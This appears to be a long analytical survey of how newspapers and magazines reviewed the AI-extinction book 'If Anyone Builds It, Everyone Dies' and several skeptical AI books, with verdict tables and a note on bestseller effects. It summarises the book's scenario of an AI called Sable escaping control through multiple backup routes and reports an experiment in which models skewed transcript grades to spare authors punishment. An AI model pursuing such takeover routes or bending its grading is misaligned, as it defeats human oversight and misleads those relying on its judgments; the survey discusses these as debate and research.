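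Wood, Byron and Watkins also bring up Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's forum in which a future AI punishes people who didn't help to create it. Byron concedes that the book mostly avoids such ideas, so readers of these reviews learned about a strange belief that has little to do with the book's argument. Wood does use the story to show how attitudes have changed, writing that it is easy to laugh at, but that 10 or 15 years ago people considered any talk of AI safety weird, and they no longer do.

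Soares gets much less attention, and Watkins credits him only with curbing Yudkowsky's wordiness. Only one of the essay's 17 paragraphs sets out the book's argument. Others cover Yudkowsky's schooling, the death of his brother in 2004, and the philosopher Simone Weil. Watkins prefers Weil's humble God to Yudkowsky's all-powerful machine.

Aron treated the book as a distraction and thought people would do better to work on "problems of science fact" such as climate change. Becker, who also objected to the book, makes a similar argument in his own. Yeager writes in *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* that Becker criticizes such visions for diverting attention from global warming, inequality and nuclear war.

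Skeptics disagree about whether the distraction is deliberate. Religion News Service quotes Bender and Hanna, who argue that some signatories of statements about AI risk use the supposed danger to attract investment or research funding. One of their examples is Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI. Becker disagrees with them about Yudkowsky and Soares, whom he calls earnest and "not grifters".

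The philosopher William MacAskill, who does worry about AI, also used the word "distraction". In his roundup *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly recommends the book, reports that MacAskill feared its demand for a worldwide halt would draw attention away from other ways of preventing harm. Aron, by contrast, wanted to move attention away from AI extinction altogether.

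### Objections to the argument

Marcus agreed with far more of the book than his reputation as a skeptic would suggest. Mowshowitz quotes a list of eight points of agreement, including that nobody knows how to make AI reliably behave as people want, that superintelligence might come relatively soon, and that the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks.

Marcus then reduces the book to three premises:

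1. Superintelligence will inevitably come, and it will be smarter than people.
2. Any AI smarter than people will inevitably try to eliminate them.
3. People can do nothing to stop it except not build it.

Marcus mostly accepts the first claim. He answers the second by pointing out that existing AIs haven't shown malice, and the third by arguing that an AI's attack might fail and that people could then fight back. Mowshowitz replies that the book predicts an AI that is indifferent to the people in its way, not malicious.

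Marcus also objects that the Sable story requires many unlikely events, so the story as a whole must be very unlikely. A plan that needs five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of working, succeeds only about 3% of the time. Mowshowitz answers that Sable tries several routes and keeps backups. An AI that could make ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. These numbers are only illustrations. Marcus thinks one failure would probably save humanity, while Mowshowitz thinks the AI could fail at some attempts and still succeed.

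Collier complains that the book barely explains fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it in a short time. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one real attempt at controlling a superintelligence. Collier thinks this follows only if the dangerous system is so different from earlier ones that people can learn nothing from studying them. If AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, researchers can learn from their failures along the way.

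Collier also questions the book's use of evidence. The book argues that we should expect AI systems to have alien goals because developers grow them instead of designing them. But Yudkowsky already expected alien goals in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design AI by hand. Collier infers that the conclusion never depended on how developers build the systems. She adds that growing AI from human writing might even make it less alien. The book's example of strangeness is "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that flew into a jealous rage at a married journalist, but jealousy is a very human motive.

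Ball makes a simpler version of the same complaint. He thinks the book explains current systems well but doesn't explain how we would get from them to an AI that could kill everyone, or why safeguards would have to fail.

McLauchlan objects that if technological civilizations usually build the kind of AI that Yudkowsky fears, such machines should have spread through space and enclosed the stars to collect their energy. The night sky would then be completely dark, but stars are still visible.

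Several critics were more skeptical of the remedy than of the danger. Levy found the proposals for preventing catastrophe even less plausible than murderous software. Collier objected to a proposed ban on owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. McLauchlan doubted that anyone would write off so much shareholder value. *Reason* treated the proposal as an attempt to outlaw promising technology.

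Ball goes furthest, arguing that the book's plan for military strikes on countries that pursue forbidden research could start a nuclear war. Soares confirmed to Wood that states should be prepared, as a last resort, to bomb data centers even in a rogue state with nuclear weapons. Watkins suggests in the *New Statesman* that the book hides Yudkowsky's extreme views to make him respectable, with "no talk of nuclear strikes" this time. That review makes the book's policy sound softer than it is.

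### Remarks on the authors' manner

The parables that open each chapter annoyed critics more than anything else in the style. In one, alien birds care about the number of stones in their nests, to show that an intelligent mind could have values that make no sense to people. In another, Aztecs wait for Spanish invaders without knowing that guns exist, to show that a superintelligence might have weapons that people can't imagine.

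Ball compared the parables to a school play about road safety and noted that the skeptics in them tend to scoff shortly before dying horribly. Byron thought the parables sometimes read like gibberish and talked both down and up to the reader. But Stephen Fry, the British actor and writer, praised the authors' "brilliant gift for analogy, metaphor and parable" in an endorsement on Penguin's British page for the audiobook.

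Critics disagreed about whether the book is readable. Aron found it "extremely readable", and Leslie admired its clarity and verve, but Becker called it "tendentious and rambling". People who follow AI closely also disagreed about which parts were best. Mowshowitz records that Piper thought the first half weaker than the second, while Timothy Lee, a skeptic of the central argument, liked the first few chapters best. One commentator compared the dispute to the photograph of a dress that some people saw as yellow and others as blue.

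Whether reviewers enjoyed the prose had little to do with whether they accepted the thesis. Aron and Leslie liked reading the book but remained unconvinced. Shakeel Hashim, reviewing it for the newsletter *Transformer*, found it a chore to read but thought it should be a wake-up call. A complaint about style is therefore poor evidence that a critic rejects the argument, although it may put off as many buyers as a rejection would.

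Byron's best-known line is that the book often reads like a message from "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". The aggregator Book Marks reprinted the passage containing that line in *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025), so it reached readers who may never have seen Byron's account of the argument.

Complaints about tone are sometimes relevant to the argument. Becker's charge of condescension has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Collier similarly complains that the authors seem to resent having to defend an obvious point, but ties this to a particular chapter and the five objections it answers, all of which, Collier says, were already in circulation in 2008. That tone may explain why the authors neglected newer criticisms.

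### Skeptical authors as reviewers

Becker reviewed the book for *The Atlantic*, and Marcus reviewed it for the *Times Literary Supplement*. Both had written skeptical books themselves. Becker's *More Everything Forever* had come out five months before his review, and Marcus's *Taming Silicon Valley* about a year before his.

Both editors could defend the choice. Few general critics can tell whether a claim about neural networks is sound, but Marcus, a cognitive scientist, could test the premises. Both men had also stated their views in public, so readers who knew their work could take those views into account, which they can't do with an unsigned trade review.

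The choice of reviewers is harder to defend on commercial grounds, because they had their own AI books on sale, possibly to some of the same readers. Their reputations were also at stake, since accepting the case for doom would have meant retracting much of what they had recently published. Informed readers could easily predict that a skeptic would reject a doom book, so they learn little from the verdict, though the reasons for it may still be good.

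Marcus's concessions are more informative than his objections, because a reader could have guessed that he would find the authors too certain, but probably not that he would agree with them on eight points. Becker conceded less, concluding that the authors hadn't made a scientific case based on evidence.

Unlike Becker, Collier belongs to the authors' own movement and might have been expected to welcome the book. Collier acknowledges the temptation to support anything that makes people take AI risk more seriously. That makes Collier's hostile review stronger evidence of a weakness in the book than Becker's, although people inside a movement can also be harsh about small differences.

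Even without the two commissioned reviews, by Becker and Marcus, hostile reviews are the largest group, with six hostile, four favorable and three divided. *The Atlantic*, which ran Becker's review, also ran an excerpt from the book. Less than a month before the review, it published *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025). According to that article's summary, the industry's apocalyptic voices were becoming harder to dismiss.

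Marcus's review was behind a paywall. In his introductory post, he advised, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." One reader of the post thought it odd to ask people not to dismiss an issue and then charge them to read about it.

### Were British papers kinder?

British newspapers were kinder than American ones, but British magazines were not. The table adds Marche's joint review to the other 15.

| | Favorable | Divided | Hostile |
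|---|---|---|---|
| British newspapers | 2 (*Guardian*, *Times*) | 1 (*Observer*) | 0 |
| American newspapers | 1 (*San Francisco Chronicle*) | 0 | 2 (*New York Times*, *Washington Post*) |
| British magazines | 0 | 1 (*Times Literary Supplement*) | 3 (*New Scientist*, *New Statesman*, *Spectator*) |
| American magazines | 1 (*Spectator* World edition) | 2 (*Wired*, *Lawfare*) | 3 (*Atlantic*, *Asterisk*, *Reason*) |

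Three of seven British reviews were hostile, compared with five of nine American ones. The comparison would change a lot if one verdict on either side were different, or if Wood's article counted as British because a British magazine owns the edition that ran it.

Even the gap between the newspapers could easily be due to chance. If two hostile verdicts were distributed at random among these six papers, both would be in American papers one time in five. Critics also don't always share their publication's nationality. Marcus wrote for a British paper but made his career in the United States.

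The British edition had a milder subtitle, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*, while the American subtitle says that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The milder wording may have helped a little with British critics, but it didn't help with Ball, Watkins or Aron.

A more important difference is that the two American newspapers with the most influence over books, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, were both hostile. American and British booksellers would have had quite different impressions of how the press received the book, even though the totals for the two countries are similar.

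### Year-end honors

*The New Yorker* included *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in its October 22, 2025 list of the best books of the year so far. In December, Anjana Ahuja chose it for the *Guardian*'s list of the year's best science and nature books, calling it "surprisingly readable and chillingly plausible".

Penguin's British page also advertises the book as a *New Statesman* book of the year, but the same magazine published a hostile review, which said that Yudkowsky's legacy was to make the world "cheaper, sillier, and more online". Most likely, one contributor picked the book for a year-end feature and another wrote the review, so a phrase such as "book of the year" may represent one person's taste.

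"Book of the Day" means even less, because it is the name of a regular review slot, not a prize. *The Guardian* gave the book that label on September 22, and the *New Zealand Listener* did so a month later. The *Listener* also gave it to a history of extremists in the 1970s that same week.

These honors show that the book had admirers at publications with high standards, but not that critics as a whole liked it, because a list of the year's best books leaves out the views of contributors who disliked a book on it.

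### Replies and later reassessments

Yudkowsky answered an early version of Collier's review, saying that his own arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Collier reported the reply in the published version and disagreed with it.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wrote a longer rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Harms points out that Sable can't improve itself much until after people have lost control, and that Yudkowsky and Soares chose this to show that their case doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Harms also defends the claim that humanity gets one attempt by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers' experience with spacecraft would help them deflect it, but they would still have only one try.

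In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier agreed that the review's formulation of the takeoff argument, the most extreme one, was "not accurate". Collier still maintained that the book's story makes sense only if the first dangerous AI is radically different from earlier systems. The exchange narrowed the disagreement more than most arguments about the book did, to how much people can learn from weaker AIs.

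Other supporters objected to factual mistakes in the reviews. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, Mowshowitz quotes Steven Adler on the *New York Times* reviewer, who had accused the book of failing to define its terms. Adler pointed to definitions of superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20. The book does contain these definitions, though a critic could still find them inadequate. Mowshowitz also complains that Aron called the argument fatally flawed but explained no flaw beyond a dispute about what it means for an AI to want something.

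Some supporters objected to criticism of the book in general. The writer Aella compared unfriendly experts to astronomers who respond to a warning about an asteroid by saying that the book about it isn't very good and the asteroid is 20% slower than the author thinks. The comparison works only if the danger is real, which Becker and Aron dispute. It works better against Collier and Hashim, who accept much of the danger, but Collier had already answered it by arguing that the details matter because they lead to different policies.

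Mowshowitz doesn't defend everything in the book either. He thinks the authors are overconfident and would add the word "probably" to the title.

No newspaper or magazine appears to have revised its verdict in 2026. The clearest reassessment comes from the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, whose writer had criticized the book for never establishing that a capable AI must come to want things. The writer later reposted the review with a note about new findings from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Researchers there had asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when they learned that a bad grade would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3% of the time when a good grade would bring the punishment.

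The writer took this as a sign that AIs might be starting to want things, but kept the original criticism of the book. That caution is reasonable, because the experiment suggests that the models had a consistent preference, which is much less than a long-term goal they would pursue against human opposition.

Soares looked back in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 interview with the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. According to the introduction, people had moved on from talking about extinction to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. If so, that counts against the idea that a bestseller and more than a dozen reviews had made doom a lasting public concern. But an interviewer who wants to present a guest as a lone holdout has reason to exaggerate the change.

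### Other doom books

Critics mostly treated Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the standard example of the genre. *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, a wider article on the subject in Metro Silicon Valley, says nobody in the "Doom-o-Sphere" outdoes them. James Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* had to compete with their book, which came out the same month, and no newspaper review of Barrat's book alone has turned up.

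Canfield's article in the *San Francisco Chronicle* covered a second doom book, probably Barrat's, given its date and subject. The joint review would have brought that book some attention it might not have received alone, but it shared the review with a book with a more memorable title.

The psychologist Michael Noetel also reviewed "two chilling new books" together for *The Conversation*. The University of Queensland's *If we don't control the AI industry, it could end up controlling* (2025) identifies them as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, of which only the first is a doom book.

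*If we don't control the AI industry, it could end up controlling*, republished in Pearls and Irritations, opens with the 16 hours in July 2025 when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. An engineer had left Grok with an old set of instructions. The episode fits both books because a reader can blame either a careless company or a technology that its makers don't understand. Hao's reporting supports the first explanation much more directly. Pairing *Empire of AI* with a book about extinction makes it sound like a warning about runaway machines.

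## Newspapers and magazines on the skeptical books

Critics reviewed the skeptical books much more favorably than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of 17 reviews of *The AI Con* and *AI Snake Oil*, 14 were favorable, two were divided and one was hostile. Yudkowsky and Soares's book got four favorable reviews out of 15. But most of the 17 reviews of the skeptical books ran in small or specialist publications, and several of the reviewers already agreed with the authors.

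The count leaves out the trade reviews and Stephen Marche's joint review in the *New York Times*. It also leaves out *Nature*, *Science*, *New Scientist* and the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. Bender and Hanna's page quotes all four, but authors choose such quotes because they are favorable.

### *The AI Con* as a corrective to hype

Five of the ten reviewers of *The AI Con* presented it mainly as a correction to exaggerated claims. Steven Poole reviewed it for *The Guardian* on May 19, 2025, six days after it came out in the United States. He praised its myth-busting and called Bender and Hanna "refreshingly sarcastic".

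The most prominent magazine review is James Gleick's *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists*, in the *New York Review of Books* of July 2025. It begins with a 1950 experiment by the mathematician Claude Shannon, who picked a passage from a collection of detective stories and asked his wife, Betty, to guess it one letter at a time. She got 69% of the letters right, because she knew a lot about which letters and words tend to follow others. Gleick explains chatbots as the same guessing game, played with whole words and vast amounts of text and computing power.

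Gleick then states, without attributing the claim to Bender and Hanna, that large language models don't think or understand and can't form mental models of the world. Models have advanced greatly since he wrote this in July 2025. One of his examples of the industry's grandiosity was a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI able to prove unsolved theorems might arrive as early as 2026, and that part of the forecast came true.

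Gleick never quite says whether *The AI Con* is a good book. He calls the other book in the review, James Boyle's *The Line*, "cogent and well-argued", but he mostly repeats Bender and Hanna's claims as facts. This endorses their position more strongly than a compliment would, but it tells readers little about how well they write. Bender and Hanna's page quotes the review's passage about models that don't think, which doesn't address the book's quality.

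Wilson (2025) had more reason to object in *What are we talking about when we talk about AI?*, a review for the Australian magazine *Inside Story*. Wilson runs a laboratory that develops AI for law enforcement and calls the field's technical progress remarkable. But Wilson liked Bender and Hanna's advice to name a system after its job, such as "automated transcription", and joked that the lab should have dropped "AI" from its name. Wilson also accepted their view that AI will make most jobs worse without replacing them, though the review dates from June 2025 and models have become far more capable since then.

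The *Bowling Green Daily News*, a regional newspaper in Kentucky, ran the warmest review. Hughey (2025), in *'The AI Con' should be required reading on AI fears*, admired the 58 pages of source notes and recommended the book to anyone who expects AI to lead to either paradise or Armageddon. Hughey admits to having always been skeptical of such promises, but doesn't think the review is a case of confirmation bias. Walters, in *Eye*, recommended the book to casual readers "without hesitation", but noted that it went to press in late 2024, too early to cover the rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

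### The political attack on technology companies

Other critics focused more on who profits from chatbots than on whether they work. In *Nothing remotely intelligent here*, a review in the British socialist daily *Morning Star*, Sinclair welcomed the book as a critique of a technology that enables oppression and environmental damage.

Two reviewers who shared these politics thought Bender and Hanna had criticized the wrong thing. In *Is AI a con?*, a review for *The Conversation*, Munn (2025) agrees that language models produce only an illusion of thinking. That judgment dates from mid-2025, before much stronger models appeared. But Munn calls attacking the machines' intelligence "a losing move", because a simulation of thinking is good enough for many jobs and managers have already committed to it. Munn cites the language-learning company Duolingo, where an engineering chief told employees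 to try an AI tool first for every task.

Munn also warns that companies can respond to criticism without changing much. When people complained that AI image generators mostly produced white faces, OpenAI added hidden words such as "Asian" or "Black" to users' requests but changed little about how it built its models. Munn doubts that individual refusal will do much either, since a well-paid consultant risks less by declining to use AI than a gig worker does.

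Marc Schroeder, a computer scientist and a vice-president of the Canadian Association of University Teachers, reviewed the book for the association. Schroeder found it persuasive but thought Bender and Hanna put too much faith in calling out hype. Schroeder argues that governments support AI adoption and that only a stronger labor movement could make them regulate it, yet the book has little about unions beyond the 2023 actors' and writers' strikes.

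Both objections come from people who think the book is broadly right and want a more effective campaign. Bender and Hanna's page quotes Munn's statement that they "successfully demonstrate that AI is a con", but leaves out Munn's next point, that similar harms hardly slowed the spread of cars or fossil fuels.

### Reviewers who said the book dismissed real abilities

The one hostile review is by Jerry Lawson, a lawyer who writes about legal technology for LLRX. In July 2025 he called *The AI Con* "a polemic disguised as analysis" and advised readers to buy *AI Snake Oil*. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor know more about the technology, and they admit that generative AI is already useful. He found no such admission in *The AI Con* and grew tired of its negativity.

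Lawson's main complaint is that Bender and Hanna so dislike how chatbots work that they won't credit what chatbots do. Lawson draws on Richard Susskind's distinction between process and outcome, and gives as an example their interview with the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz. Kantrowitz said that ChatGPT had helped him make the most of a short trip to Paris. Bender and Hanna told Kantrowitz, who doesn't speak French, to worry less about efficiency, read French newspapers and ask people in the city for tips.

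The review also accuses Bender and Hanna of mixing up two technologies. Credit scoring and facial recognition have well-known faults, but those faults are weak evidence about language models. But Wilson wrote that Bender and Hanna acknowledge early on that helpful AI systems exist, and Schroeder thought they helped readers tell the systems apart. Both sides can be partly right, because the concessions that reviewers mention are mostly about machine learning in general, while Lawson wanted a concession about chatbots.

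Lawson also questions the book's scholarship. Bender and Hanna promise in their preface to cite their sources, but on page 97 they quote and criticize an unnamed Wharton professor who thinks AI could greatly widen access to education. Lawson identifies him as Ethan Mollick, who wrote a bestselling book on working with AI. Bender and Hanna's evidence against Mollick is that "we know from a long history of ed tech" that AI won't do this. Lawson, who once taught in a crowded school in one of the poorest counties in West Virginia, thinks AI would have helped there. Hughey's 58 pages of notes don't address this complaint about one missing name and one unsupported claim.

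Some of Lawson's points are weaker. Lawson compares errors caused by careless users to car accidents caused by untrained drivers. But Gleick mentions lawyers whom courts caught citing nonexistent precedents. The lawyers should have checked, but a chatbot had invented the cases. Whether phrases such as "mathy maths" are funny is mostly a matter of taste, since Walters and others enjoyed the jokes.

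Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, criticized the book on more technical grounds in *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science* (The India Forum, 2025). Raju doesn't dispute the book's politics and agrees that companies sell courts and welfare agencies opaque, biased software, but argues that recent advances are still major science. Bender and Hanna discuss researchers who misuse AI but don't mention that part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for using an AI model to predict how proteins fold.

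Raju then argues against the claim that language models only repeat what they have absorbed:

1. A modern model has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. The number of possible sequences of six tokens is therefore more than 100,000 multiplied by itself six times, or 10³⁰.
3. That is far more than all the sentences people have ever written, so a model can't have memorized an answer to every long question.
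4. A model that still answers sensibly must have formed some compact internal representation of language and the world.

The third step rules out memorizing whole answers, but a critic could reply that a model might still stitch together fragments. Raju's other evidence is a better answer to that objection. Researchers trained a model only on written records of the board game Othello and found inside it a representation of the game that nobody had programmed. Gleick had denied a month earlier that language models could form mental models of the world. The Othello result shows that training on symbols alone can produce more than word statistics, though one small model of one board game doesn't prove that chatbots understand people.

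Raju also rejects the line Wilson liked, that AI won't take people's jobs but will make those jobs worse. Raju warns that programmers in India could lose work, much as textile workers in Mumbai and Ahmedabad did about 40 years ago. Raju argues that the authors underestimate AI's social harm because they underestimate AI, and wants their warnings to be stronger. Raju still called language models "severely limited", but that was in August 2025, before another year of rapid progress.

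These reviewers weren't alone. At least one blogger turned the accusation around in the title of a post, *"The AI Con" Con*.

### *AI Snake Oil* as a consumer guide

Reviewers of *AI Snake Oil* usually described it as a practical guide. Quill's September 2024 review for *Science News*, *A new book tackles AI hype*, starts with a failed web search. Quill wanted to read about oceans in the solar system that aren't made of water, and Google's AI summary suggested Enceladus, a moon of Saturn with a saltwater ocean. Quill recommends the book to policymakers, office workers and anyone who searches online.

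Air Mail, an online weekly, introduced the authors in October 2024 as two computer scientists who hope the public can "get a few things straight" before giving in to AI. *Good AI, bad AI*, in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine Shaastra, calls the book a useful primer despite its "clickbait title" and describes the authors as positive about AI on balance. The Indian business daily Hindu BusinessLine (2024) promised readers everything they ever wanted to know about AI.

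The guide works partly by giving readers questions to ask. LLRX's *Recognizing And Dealing With AI Snake Oil* (2025) highlights an example for lawyers. Dozens of papers claimed that software could predict court decisions with high accuracy, but many had fed it words from the judge's opinion, which weren't available before the decision. Once researchers removed those words, the software lost its predictive power.

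Vij's review in a Stanford journal, *Navigating the AI Hype*, retells a more alarming case. A model that predicted pneumonia outcomes rated asthma patients as lower risk and fit to go home early, which might have killed some of them. Vij quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's lesson that "a good prediction is not a good decision" and calls the book indispensable. The review also repeats their 2024 view that generative models match patterns and don't reason, though models have advanced greatly since then.

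Narayanan and Kapoor call themselves "enthusiastic users of generative AI", and reviewers seem to have trusted them more for it. In *AI is Everywhere*, a review in the Indian journal *The Book Review*, Khan (2025) praises them for being free of ideology and for wisely avoiding the debate about existential risk. The second point isn't quite accurate, because their fifth chapter discusses whether artificial general intelligence would be a threat, though Khan may have meant that they don't dwell on it. Hughey also reviewed the book, in *'AI Snake Oil' dives into technology's capabilities* (2025), and recommended it to people enamored with AI's seemingly infinite possibilities.

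Joshua Rothman's *New Yorker* essay of August 2024 is the important exception. Rothman discussed the book alongside one by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, praised its treatment of questions about being human, and noted that all three authors are deeply skeptical of what AI can achieve. "Perhaps they shouldn't be," Rothman added, after talking to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. An extract on a Privacy + Security Academy page includes the praise but not that sentence. Rothman's doubt about their skepticism is more plausible now than it was in 2024, given the models released since.

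Academic reviewers raised narrower points. Alexya Martinez, in *Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly*, wanted more about countries outside the West. Boulter's *Review of AI Snake Oil* (July 2026) compares "AI" to the "plastic words" of the scholar Uwe Pörksen, vague terms that turn up everywhere. It appeared almost two years after the book, too late to affect early sales. *Nature* had already included the book in its list of ten essential reads from 2024.

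### The answers side by side

The table uses the same categories as the one for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Reviewer and publication | Verdict | Frame | Mostly about | Known stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***The AI Con*** | | | | |
| Poole, *The Guardian* | Favorable | Corrective | Argument | None |
| Gleick, *New York Review of Books* | Favorable | Corrective | Argument | None |
| Wilson, *Inside Story* | Favorable | Corrective | Argument | Runs an AI laboratory |
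| Hughey, *Bowling Green Daily News* | Favorable | Corrective | Argument | Already a skeptic |
| Walters, *Eye* | Favorable | Corrective | Argument | None |
| Munn, *The Conversation* | Favorable | Political attack | Argument | Had published similar criticism |
| Sinclair, *Morning Star* | Favorable | Political attack | Argument | Socialist newspaper |
| Schroeder, Canadian Association of University Teachers | Favorable | Political attack | Argument | Officer of the association |
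| Raju, *The India Forum* | Divided | Political attack that overreaches on science | Argument | None |
| Lawson, LLRX | Hostile | Overreaching polemic | Both | None |
| ***AI Snake Oil*** | | | | |
| Quill, *Science News* | Favorable | Consumer guide | Argument | None |
| Vij, Stanford journal | Favorable | Consumer guide | Argument | None |
| Khan, *The Book Review* | Favorable | Consumer guide | Argument | None |
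| Shaastra | Favorable | Consumer guide | Argument | None |
| Hindu BusinessLine | Favorable | Corrective | Argument | None |
| Hughey, regional review | Favorable | Corrective | Argument | Already a skeptic |
| Rothman, *The New Yorker* | Divided | Corrective, perhaps too skeptical | Argument | None |

None of these critics wrote mainly about the authors' personalities. Bender and Hanna are as combative as Yudkowsky, but reviewers treated their sarcasm as a feature of the writing rather than a sign of something wrong with them.

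Five of the 14 favorable reviews came from people or publications that were already clearly sympathetic. Excluding those five leaves nine favorable reviews, two divided and one hostile, which is still far better than the doom book's reception. The remaining gap could reflect the choice of publications, since most of these never reviewed the doom book, or critics may have found skepticism easier to accept.

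### The other skeptical books

The *New York Times* and *The Atlantic* both praised Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, but the known praise comes from publishers' pages, which don't show whether either publication also had reservations.

No newspaper review of Gary Marcus's *Taming Silicon Valley* has turned up, though there may be reviews from 2024 that are hard to find. Walters recommends it in passing in *Eye*, as one of several books that deal intelligently with AI.

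For Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, too, the only review that has turned up is from a customer. *Review of Erik Larson's THE MYTH OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (Dembski, 2021) reposts a five-star Amazon review from April 2021, which calls the book the best critique of the idea that machines will soon match human intelligence. William Dembski is best known for promoting intelligent design, so he had his own reasons to welcome a book that sets minds apart from machines. The review also predates enormous advances in AI models.

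A former Obama administration official reviewed Cory Doctorow's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* in July 2026. The summary line of Quillette's *The Modern Mythology of AI* (2026) calls language models "incredibly useful, even astonishing" but denies that they think. A reviewer can apparently agree with the skeptics that models don't think and still rate their abilities more highly than the skeptics do.

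### Prizes and praise for *Empire of AI*

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* won more honors than any of the other books. Hao's website lists the National Book Critics Circle Award, the Los Angeles Times Book Award, the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for journalism, a Whiting Award and the Porchlight Business Book Award. It also lists six publications that chose the book as a book of the year, including the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and *The Economist*.

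Tim Wu, a law professor and longtime critic of large technology companies, reviewed Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* for the *New York Times* on May 19, 2025, the day before its publication. Penguin Random House quotes him as calling it "excellent and deeply reported." His review also covered Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a biography of Sam Altman that draws on many of the same sources, and he considered Hao's book the broader, darker and more critical.

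Some critics used Hao's reporting to argue about which AI problems deserve attention. The reviewer for the socialist magazine *Jacobin* thought Hao had shown that it is wrong to focus on hypotheticals when AI already has so many problems. Benjamin Wallace-Wells wrote in *The New Yorker* that Hao argues persuasively that the public should think less about AI's supposed sentience and more about labor and the environment. Sentience and extinction are separate questions, though, because a machine could be dangerous without feeling anything. The *Vulture* reviewer read the book in nearly the opposite way, praising its account of the "catastrophic places" OpenAI will probably take us to.

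In November 2025, after the writer Andy Masley and others checked the book's environmental figures, Hao acknowledged that a unit conversion error had overstated one Chilean data center's water use by a factor of 1,000. Wu's review came out before anyone noticed the mistake. It doesn't affect Hao's reporting on OpenAI or low-paid workers, but it weakens the contrast between solid present harms and speculative future ones. The National Book Critics Circle gave the book its nonfiction award in March 2026.

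Most of the praise was for reporting, and the Bernstein award is for journalism. Critics could honor Hao's work without deciding whether AI is overrated, so the prizes are poor evidence that the literary world preferred skepticism to doom.

### Stand-alone reviews in large newspapers

A book gets more space in a review of its own than in an article it shares with other books. The count below covers national newspapers and big-city dailies in Britain and the United States, except the *Morning Star*, which is national but small.

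| Book | Stand-alone reviews found | Other coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 4: *Guardian*, *Times*, *Observer*, *Washington Post* | Joint reviews in the *New York Times* and *San Francisco Chronicle* |
| *The AI Con* | 1: *Guardian* | Joint review in the *New York Times*; *Financial Times* interview with Bender |
| *More Everything Forever* | Probably 1: *New York Times* | None found |
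| *Empire of AI* | Possibly 1: *Financial Times* | Joint review in the *New York Times* |
| *AI Snake Oil* | None found | Hindu BusinessLine in India |
| *Taming Silicon Valley* | None found | None found |
| *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | None found | None found |

No review of *The AI Con* was found in the *Washington Post* or the *Wall Street Journal*. Counts of zero are less reliable than counts of one or four, especially for the older books. But the difference between the two main rivals is probably real, because both came out in 2025 and had authors or supporters who collected press coverage.

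### Why the coverage differed

*AI Snake Oil*, *Taming Silicon Valley* and Larson's book may lack reviews in large newspapers because university presses published them. That doesn't explain why *The AI Con* had only one, since its publisher, Harper, is as well placed as Little, Brown to get a book to review editors.

The size of the claim better explains the difference between the main pair. Editors can hardly ignore a book that says everyone will die, even if they only want a reviewer to rebut it. By May 2025, the complaint that companies exaggerate AI was familiar, even to people who agreed with it. Schroeder thought critical readers would find *The AI Con* "well trod ground", and Lawson thought it added little to *AI Snake Oil*.

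*The AI Con* also came out at an unlucky time, a week before Hao's and Hagey's books about OpenAI, which the *New York Times* covered in Wu's joint review. An editor with room for one article on AI that month could easily have preferred two books with new reporting on the most famous company in the field.

Whether a reviewer agreed with the author probably affected the verdicts more than the number of reviews did. Becker and Marcus both reviewed the doom book, but no author of a doom book reviewed *The AI Con* or *AI Snake Oil* for any publication in the table. Editors sent the doom book to its opponents and the skeptical books mostly to sympathizers or neutral readers. If Soares had reviewed *The AI Con*, the book would very likely have had a second hostile review.

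## Whether reviews and bestseller lists sell books

A place on the *New York Times* bestseller list and a review in the newspaper both raise a book's sales, and even a bad review probably helps a little-known author. But the gains are usually only a few percent over a year. Most of the research is about novels.

The effects of reviews and bestseller lists on sales are hard to measure, because editors tend to review books that would have sold well anyway, and lists rank books by sales. Comparing listed books with unlisted ones would mostly show which books were already popular. Economists have therefore looked for cases where accident or timing separates the effect of publicity from the effect of the book's appeal.

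### What a place on the *Times* list adds

*Bestseller Lists and Product Variety* (Sorensen, 2006; journal version 2007) used weekly BookScan figures for 1,217 hardcover novels from 2001 and 2002. The *New York Times* then estimated national rankings from a survey of nearly 4,000 bookstores, so its list sometimes left out a book that had outsold the 15th title. Sorensen found 182 such omissions. He compared 75 omitted books that should have ranked 13th to 15th with 44 that entered the list at those ranks.

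Sales of the listed books fell by an average of 7.6% in the week they first appeared on the list, while sales of the omitted books fell by 22.7%. Being listed therefore seems to have raised sales by about 19% that week. If the list had no effect, a gap that large would turn up about 8% of the time.

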